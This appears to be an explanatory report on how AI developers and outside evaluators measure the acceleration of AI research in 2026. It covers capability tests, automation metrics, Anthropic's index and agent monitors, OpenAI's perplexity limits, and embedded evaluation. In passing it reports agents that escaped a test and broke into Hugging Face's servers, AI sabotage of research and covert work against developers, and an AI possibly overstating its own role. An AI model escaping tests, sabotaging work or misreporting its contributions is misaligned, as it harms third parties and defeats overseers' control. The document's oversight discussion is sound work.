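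On 20 November, METR published a revision by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

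The longer tasks should help METR distinguish between the strongest models. The open-ended tasks cover abilities that the old suite largely left out, but they are less suitable for a quick weekly reading because someone has to judge whether a new evaluation is any good.

Benchmark tasks tend to be more clear-cut than real work, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the tasks that AI can complete in real research, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google. For a tripwire, overstating ability is safer than understating it, because it causes a false alarm rather than letting a model cross the threshold unnoticed. But a company that has responded to several false alarms may hesitate to act on a real one.

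### Quick tests followed by full ones

Defenders of checkpoint evaluation can object that a test quick enough to run weekly is too shallow to show whether a model is dangerous. The trial of Mythos 5.2 on scientific tasks, for example, needed teams of experts and graders to show how much the model helped and how weak the resulting plans were.

Supporters of rolling evaluation can accept this and use a two-stage design, in which the quick test only decides when to run the full battery of slow ones. Karnofsky's second paper provides the basis for this design by proposing "limit evals", the hardest tests of a dangerous ability that a developer could in principle run and use for important decisions. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Because limit evals are difficult and costly to run, developers can design cheaper, more practical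 tests of skills a model would need to pass them. For example, a model that cannot identify an obvious mistake in a photograph of a laboratory experiment is unlikely to guide an amateur through the whole procedure.

The quick test should therefore miss as few dangerous models as possible, even if it produces extra false alarms. At the weekly rate in the table, a company would run between two and three unnecessary full batteries a year, compared with 52 full batteries if it ran one every week. If the full battery also gave a false alarm 5% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the quick test's false alarms, both tests would give a false alarm together about once every eight years.

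The full battery can take weeks, and staff may be using the model throughout. So the developer should respond to the first alarm with temporary precautions, such as limiting access and tightening security, as well as further tests. These precautions need to be mild enough that the developer will tolerate two or three false alarms a year. Karnofsky argues that if the model then does well on a limit eval, the developer should assume it may well have the dangerous ability and apply the more burdensome safeguards, since no practical test remains that could settle the question.

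A two-stage design still needs some scheduled full evaluations, because a quick test can miss an ability its designers did not think of. The design also stops saving work once models do well on every quick test, because each result then sets off the tripwire. The company then has to run the full evaluation on every important snapshot or find a harder quick test. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that easy tests would stop being reassuring as models improved. By 2026, METR's original suite, which was far more demanding than a quiz, could no longer give a reliable upper limit for the strongest models.

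## The case for measuring how far AI is building AI

However often a developer runs a capability test, it can only measure a model that already exists. By the time the score rises, the research behind the improvement is over, and the developer may already be applying the same methods to its next model. People who want to measure the development process hope to notice the change while that research is still going on.

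Suppose that in January a company's AI agents become able to run experiments on their own. Researchers use the results to design a training run that starts in April and ends in July, and the company holds its full round of tests in August. Weekly tests of snapshots of the model in training might pick up the improvement in May. A record of whether people or AI agents were running the experiments could show the change in February, leaving the company two months to tighten its security or reconsider the run before it starts.

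This early notice is also vague. The company would learn from the February record that AI was doing more of the research, but it would still have to test the next model to learn whether it was better at biology or hacking.

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that public benchmarks are informative about what models can do but can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. A high score doesn't show whether researchers trust a model with real research tasks, or how much time it saves them when they do.

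Benchmarks are of some use for this purpose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, presents a method for putting models on a common scale that can detect rapid accelerations in progress. But the method needs scores from models that companies have already built, and a jump in those scores could come from a bigger budget as easily as from AI doing the research.

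### Fourteen things to measure

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026 and sorted them by where the data would come from.

| Source of the data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments on AI systems | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams on those tasks; how often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; compute efficiency |
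| Surveys of staff | Reported AI use and productivity gains; AI use in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company structure and spending | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; distribution of compute; capital share of spending; what AI may do without approval |

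Some of these metrics are about the pace of research, and others, such as the defect records, about whether people still understand and control it. The five below are among the most useful for judging how far automation has gone and whether it is speeding up progress.

**Compute efficiency** is the amount by which better methods have reduced the computation needed for a given result:

efficiency gain = computation once needed ÷ computation now needed for the same score

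If a model needed 8 × 10^24 operations to reach a certain score last year and a new one needs 2 × 10^24, efficiency has increased fourfold. If AI were finding better methods faster than people had, the yearly gain in efficiency should become larger and stay that way. Measuring this gain accurately can be expensive, because a company may have to train extra models it will never use. Chan and colleagues suggest saving money by concentrating on post-training or by making rough estimates from existing runs.

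The ratio shows how much less computation a given score now takes, not how high a score is possible. Reaching 50% on a benchmark could take less computation every year while the best model remained stuck at 75%. The cause of a gain is also uncertain, since better data and larger training runs can both contribute. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind current language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of neural network at one amount of computation and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that amount. A company's efficiency gain could therefore grow just because it had trained on a larger scale, without any new idea from a human or an AI.

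**Researcher time allocation** is the share of time researchers spend on each kind of work, measured by software that classifies what is on their screens. The categories include research itself, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading papers, and work with AI, such as giving it instructions and reviewing its output. The company would report the average share for each category and track it over months. A large shift from doing research to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation, and it would come from ordinary work instead of a test.

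Time is a poor measure of output, however. A researcher may spend less time on a task but think harder, and the software can't record an idea that someone has on the way home. Researchers may also spend their time differently because the company's priorities have changed. And some employees will object to software that monitors their screens.

**AI use in high-stakes decisions** is a survey about choices such as launching a training run, dividing compute between teams, or releasing a model. Staff would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation they adopted with little change. They would also rate how crucial AI was to the decision and describe how they supervised it. A company could add these questions to the form managers already sign to approve a training run.

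This metric covers the direction of research, which coding benchmarks mostly leave out. Its main weakness is that the answers are subjective, and researchers may prefer to play down how much they relied on AI. It also records how much AI was involved but not how good its contributions were. If managers make worse decisions when they lean heavily on AI, the figure could rise while progress slows.

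**Distribution of compute usage** measures how a company divides its computation among activities such as pretraining, post-training, experiments, serving customers, and internal inference, which means running finished models for its own work. If AI agents are taking over research, internal inference should grow. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing it with the computation used to serve customers. If both double, the company may simply be growing, but if only internal inference doubles, automation is a more likely explanation.

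But a fall in customer demand would change the balance too, as would a discovery that made some activities cheaper to run. Companies may also draw the lines between activities differently, which makes the companies hard to compare. They are reluctant to share these figures, since competitors could learn about their resources and productivity. Many stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024.

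**Capital share of spending** is the simplest of the five to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

A company that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80%. That share should rise as AI replaces human work. But if the company doubled its compute budget for a larger training run, the share would rise to 89% without any automation. Higher chip prices or wasteful use of chips would also raise it.

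### Why one reading is not enough

Chan and colleagues want companies to read the metrics together because each has different weaknesses, so one can help to explain a change in another. For example, the company whose capital share rose from 80% to 89% could check its distribution of compute and how its researchers spend their time. If the extra money went to training and researchers were still writing as much code as before, the company was probably just investing more. If the money went to internal inference and researchers had moved from writing code to reviewing it, automation would be the better explanation. The defect records would then help to show whether the AI's work was good.

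The same approach guards against false reassurance from hiring figures. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, because each researcher can accomplish more with AI's help. A company could therefore hire more researchers even while automation advanced quickly. Staff surveys can mislead in either direction, because people may overestimate a new tool's benefits while it is a novelty, then underestimate them once they take it for granted.

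Combining metrics helps less with faults they share. The companies would collect most of the data themselves, and each might define its categories differently. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations corroborate the figures or collect some of them using standard methods.

They also concede that many of the metrics lag, recording automation only after it has happened. Such a reading comes too late to anticipate the automation, but it can still give early warning of the models that the automation helps to produce. In the earlier example, the February record came a month after the change in research but two months before the training run. The advantage would be much smaller if the agents' discoveries went into a short round of post-training the following week.

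Chan and colleagues rely mainly on AI's scores on research tasks to warn that automation itself is coming. The case for measuring the process therefore still depends partly on testing models, and they acknowledge that those scores can only imprecisely forecast real automation.

A harder problem is that research may not speed up in proportion to the share of it that AI does. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, its parts must be done in sequence, and AI works ten times as fast on whatever it takes over. When AI does half the work, the project takes 55 days. At 90% it takes 19 days, and at 100% it takes 10. Automating the final tenth nearly doubles the pace, but it would look like a small step on a chart of AI's share of the work. Chan and colleagues give high-level research direction as an example of a task that could limit the overall pace in this way until AI could do it.

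IFP, an American think tank, proposes identifying the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move resources from those activities into spreading the benefits of existing AI or making automated research safer. In the example, a threshold of 95% would leave very little time to act before the largest increase in pace, so the safety margin would have to be wide. The most dangerous tasks might need their own thresholds.

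### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic began publishing measurements of this kind on 17 September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. The first measurement is a prototype called the R&D Automation Index.

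The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, which runs from AL0 to AL5. Anthropic drew on internal work records, including Slack messages, and had Claude rate how much of each piece of work AI had done. The table gives the descriptions and results in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, along with shares calculated from them.

| Level | How the work gets done | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
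|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | With no AI, or with less help than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | AI finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person | None |

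Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% six months later. Part of that increase may reflect where the boundary between AL3 and AL4 lies. Work crosses it when a person stops directing the work closely and starts supervising it. If a small improvement makes a model reliable enough for that, many similar tasks can move to AL4 in the same month.

The boundary below AL3 has the opposite problem, because Anthropic already does more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above, and that figure has little room to rise. Future warnings will have to come from the share of work that Claude leads and from the first work to reach AL5.

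Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If Claude consistently overstated its own role, every figure would be too high, but the trend could still be roughly right. Changing the rating model would be a bigger problem, because a new version of Claude might classify the same records differently. The results could also shift if record-keeping changed, for example if staff started documenting AI's work more thoroughly than their own.

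The index also does not measure speed. If Claude leads a quarter of the work, research is not necessarily a quarter faster. Counts of AI-written commits (code changes) do not measure speed either.

Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Chan and colleagues worry that automated researchers will produce more than people can check, and people at Anthropic were already directly reviewing only a tiny fraction of the agents' work.

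Anthropic's compute figures are narrower than the distribution Chan and colleagues want. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the AI-driven part. These figures show how Anthropic split its research compute between safety and other work, but not whether internal inference was growing faster than customer use, which would indicate automation. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers both percentages conservative and regards compute as an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

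Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly. METR later published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it, so more access does not guarantee a clear interpretation.

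### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could transform progress by contributing to just one part of researchers' work, the search for better pretraining methods. He thinks the usual discussion of AI replacing researchers overlooks this important possibility. In a post OpenAI published in November 2026, he proposed tracking how good the pretrained models are, regardless of whether people or AI improved them.

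His measure is perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. Log-perplexity measures how surprised the model is, on average, by the token that actually comes next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three tokens that then appear. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. Perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, is e^0.77, or about 2.15. The model is therefore about as uncertain as if it were choosing among slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

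The text has to be "held out" of the training data, because otherwise the model could do well by memorizing it. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki says he chose this dataset because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining progress.

The table gives the values he published, with log-perplexity converted to perplexity.

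| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Abilities that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | An unnamed recent model | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
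| 0.68 to 0.7 | 2.0 | Future models | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

One argument for perplexity is that it stays useful longer than individual benchmarks. Most tests that suited GPT-2 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, and modern tests would have been pointless for GPT-2. Another is that a fall in perplexity could at least warn testers to look harder for new abilities. Pachocki expects such abilities at the level in the last row of the table but doesn't know what they will be, and he accepts that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

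Pachocki uses mathematics as an example of how suddenly this can happen. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results. He thinks deep learning research could change in a similar way, with a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

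He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them. He also proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until it had reached a specific safety milestone. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he didn't set the first limit or a date.

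Some people at METR welcomed the proposal. Mowshowitz reports that one of them, who writes as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computation alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently. A perplexity limit would account for better training methods because they lower perplexity.

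### Objections to perplexity

The most serious objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and from models that reason step by step.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI had found cheaper ways to improve its models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and gives a chip shortage as another reason. GPT-4.5 was mostly a bigger pretrained model, and many people found it disappointing. An alarm tied to perplexity might have gone off for GPT-4.5 but not for the much more useful GPT-5.2.

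Pachocki admits that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. He argues that pretraining creates the abilities and later training brings them out. GPT-4 could already reason usefully to some extent, which is why OpenAI developed that ability further. This may explain where abilities come from, but it makes perplexity a weaker guide to what a model can do today. GPT-4 had a reading of 0.91 in 2023, and a far more capable system had a similar reading in late 2025. Any limit would need the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions.

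Comparing developers is also difficult because they use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose a model's surprise over a line of code adds up to 3. Log-perplexity is 0.75 if the tokenizer divides the line into four tokens, and 1 if it divides it into three. That difference is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model that solved open mathematics problems. OpenAI itself changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this.

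Dividing the surprise by the number of bytes solves this part of the problem, since 3 ÷ 12 is 0.25 whichever tokenizer the developer uses. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested a version of this called bits-per-byte. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's held-out code, with OpenAI's permission. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, which it considered close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the scores are directly comparable.

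Bits-per-byte scores would still depend on training data, which differs between developers. A model that has seen a lot of code similar to OpenAI's will do better on OpenAI's test without necessarily being more capable overall. Pachocki recognises this difficulty and believes developers can find ways to compare models fairly once they commit to transparency. Mowshowitz thinks that, at first, the trend within each company's models matters more than comparisons between companies.

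Even the trend at OpenAI is uncertain. The company acknowledges that it has little held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. OpenAI treats the steep improvement in 2026 as real and attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute. It attributes a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models.

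An index of AI-led work could have missed much of the acceleration if OpenAI is right that people and money caused most of it. Perplexity showed the improvement but not its cause, so measuring AI's contribution to the acceleration would still require records of who did the research.

Lower perplexity doesn't even guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models if that model is more confident. For example, on ten questions with two possible answers each, one model might give the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time. The answer it rates more likely is then always correct, and its log-perplexity is 0.51. Another model might give the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.01 on the tenth. It gets one question wrong, but its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.47.

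It is also uncertain whether falling perplexity caused the breakthrough in mathematics. Mowshowitz notes that many things about the models were improving at the same time, so perplexity and mathematical ability could have improved together without being closely linked. Pachocki himself says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. His forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.7 is therefore an extrapolation from a few earlier models.

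Setting a limit is harder still because nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach. It can't fall to zero, because part of any text is unpredictable. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.3, the same step would remove only about a sixth. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so developers could agree on a limit that looked only slightly below their current models' log-perplexity and still allow a very large jump in ability.

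## The case for outside evaluators working inside the companies

Most of the tests and measures described so far reach the public through the company that ran them, which chooses which models to test, how to define each measure and which results to publish. The company also has a stake in the results. If Anthropic found that AI had doubled its pace of progress, its policy would call for stronger safeguards, and in autumn 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The case for embedded evaluators doesn't depend on anyone lying, because a company can pick the most comfortable reading of an uncertain number without saying anything false.

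Proponents think outside evaluators need ongoing access to a company's underlying records. An evaluator who comes in for two weeks to test one model, as METR did with Opus 5.5, learns about that model, but one who works there every week can ask why a figure has changed or notice that staff have moved on to a stronger model than the one in the latest report.

### From a short audit to continuous verification

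*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for rating how much confidence an outside check deserves. AAL-1, the lowest, is a time-limited audit. AAL-4 is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. As the levels rise, auditors get deeper access and rely less on the company's own account.

The assurance an audit provides depends on how long evaluators stay and what they can see. A company that knows an audit will end in March can postpone a risky experiment until April, and continuous verification removes that option. But an evaluator who stayed all year and read only the company's own summaries would provide little more assurance than one who visited briefly. To provide the highest level of assurance, auditors would need evidence that the company could not have staged for them.

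### The pledges and what followed

Amodei promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators such as METR verify that Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments and assess how well its models were aligned, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Altman said on 12 September OpenAI would do the same.

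The terms took longer to settle. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing their trade secrets. But the information a competitor would most like to have can also show how risky a model is.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. It is also developing three tiers of access, so "embedded evaluator" can mean different things. In the first tier, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still redact. METR is in the third tier,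 which adds access similar to an employee's.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as Reuters reports them, with those of Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers.

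| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company hardware and office space | Six people, for four months |
| What they can see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can | Selected models, including unreleased ones; relevant training data; test results; monitoring systems |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Conversations mainly with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
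| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Response to redactions | METR can question them publicly without revealing what they cover | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff (both reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

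What the evaluators assess matters at least as much as their access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. These tasks mostly concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. None of them measures how fast OpenAI's models are improving or how much of that improvement is due to AI.

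### METR's 11 weeks of research at Anthropic

METR measured the pace of progress at Anthropic in a separate project that began before the pledges. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

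METR says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that it saw test scores for unreleased models and records of how efficient Anthropic's training had become. It also saw how much computation went into training in different areas, how much the company spent on running AI agents, how many people the company employed, and which staff had contributed to which advances. METR read internal analyses and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews.

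METR saw far more than outside evaluators usually do, but Anthropic still set limits. The agreed scope of the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases the company withheld relevant information. METR also depended on two Anthropic researchers who collected much of the data, analysed it and commented on the work. An investigation that has a fixed end and relies on the company's help to find the evidence seems closer to the bottom than the top of the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

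METR published its findings on 5 November. Its main estimate came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score for each model. METR compared how quickly the scores had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = yearly rise in score since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before October 2025

METR estimated that Anthropic's best score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version gave a figure of around two.

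METR's overall judgment also drew on other evidence and was less precise. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. A year at 1.3 times that pace brings less than four months of extra progress, while a year at three times brings two extra years. Developers and governments might reasonably respond very differently to those two rates.

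*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, attributes the conclusion about the doubling to "most" of the METR staff on the project and mentions significant internal disagreement. The team had reason to start out sceptical, because improvements usually become harder to find over time, so a marked acceleration would probably require a large increase in another research input.

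The finding applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or model can check, and progress on messier work could be slower. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, also report METR's concern that the earlier figures understated Anthropic's progress, which would exaggerate the change. In the example above, if the old rate had really been 13 points a year, the acceleration would be only about 1.5. METR also noted that the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had recently increased further and the index had at times underestimated growth in the models' real-world effects.

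### How METR judged AI's share

METR first considered whether the trend had changed because Anthropic was using more compute. But the company's compute had also grown every year before October 2025, and the earlier trend already reflected that growth, so compute would have had to start growing faster to explain the change. METR had the company's figures for training compute in many areas and was confident that faster growth was not the cause.

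The other explanations were harder to rule out. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but according to 80,000 Hours, METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted so long. Interviews pointed towards AI as the cause. One researcher said people found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at a time and seeing which worked. Staff said that AI mostly helped human researchers, though METR saw signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

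METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 above the old pace, and without AI Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR stressed that the 80% was very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

The timing seems to give the estimate some support, because the scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But METR thought other causes also played a large part in late 2025, which weakens this evidence. The estimate therefore relies more on how long the acceleration has continued and on evidence that outsiders can't see.

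Staff surveys produced much higher figures, which METR largely discounted. In informal Slack polls, people using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity is not the company's rate of progress. In a separate METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR had doubts about that estimate too.

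### Anthropic's reply and the critics

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research, but thought it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions by saying that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his statement.

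The argument about helping competitors is reasonable, but it means outsiders must take much of the finding on trust. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. Its full report ran to about 100 pages, and outsiders have mainly been able to debate the benchmark scores, which Anthropic allowed it to publish.

Toby Ord's criticism concerns those scores. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs often produce a single jump in ability. If 5 of the 19 points in the example came from such a jump, the underlying rate would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate, matching Ord's estimate. METR's finding on compute doesn't fully answer his criticism, because a company's total training compute can grow at its usual rate while one model gets an unusually large share. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores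 were not the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left in. He may be right, but outsiders can't check his claim.

Comparisons with other companies also make the acceleration look smaller. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced by it.

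OpenAI later published a study of its own research. On a measure similar to METR's, it found only a small increase in its rate of progress, even though many employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Mother Jones judged the data richer than anything in the public version of METR's report, but no outside evaluator had checked it. Although METR had checked Anthropic's evidence, it could not show readers most of it. The two companies may really differ, but it will be hard to know until one organisation measures both in the same way.

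### Did access change the answer?

In September, Anthropic estimated its acceleration at 1.5 or more and found no sustained doubling. Six weeks later, METR estimated it at 1.9. Most of the increase has a simpler explanation than outsiders discovering something the company had missed or hidden.

METR explained that its figure was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic also had those models and could have made the same calculation, so the new data probably affected the headline number more than having outside evaluators inside the company did.

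Access made a clearer difference to what the public learned. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, along with other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. 80,000 Hours reports that METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. If the August statement was based on those numbers, readers of the public report could not have known that it was accurate by a margin of only 0.03, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

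Access also allowed METR to investigate causes, which is much harder from documents alone. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own case. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and thought the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR could identify these weaknesses from the report, but it needed the company's records to estimate AI's share itself and to rule out compute as an explanation.

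Even with this estimate, people could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it already had. The policy requires a doubling to which AI has contributed substantially, and 1.9 is hard to distinguish from two. But the Opus 5.5 system card refers to a doubling attributable to AI, which could mean that AI's contribution must be enough on its own. By the calculation above, AI alone raised the pace to only about 1.7 times the old one. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic settled the matter in its latest stock-market filing by accepting that it has crossed the threshold. *Iron Makes Iron* quotes the weaker phrase "may imminently meet", perhaps from a different version of the filing.

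However, METR stopped collecting evidence on 29 October and issued one report, so the study did not test continuous access and resembled a long checkpoint evaluation of a company. Evaluators who stayed permanently could examine the next set of unreleased models without waiting for another investigation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need to talk to the people who produced the records. A dispute over such conversations began at OpenAI weeks after Altman's pledge. In early October, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

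Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. For the investigation, OpenAI let METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research work in its offices for six days. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

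OpenAI had suspected the three of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with the researcher to disappear. The company dismissed all three a week later.

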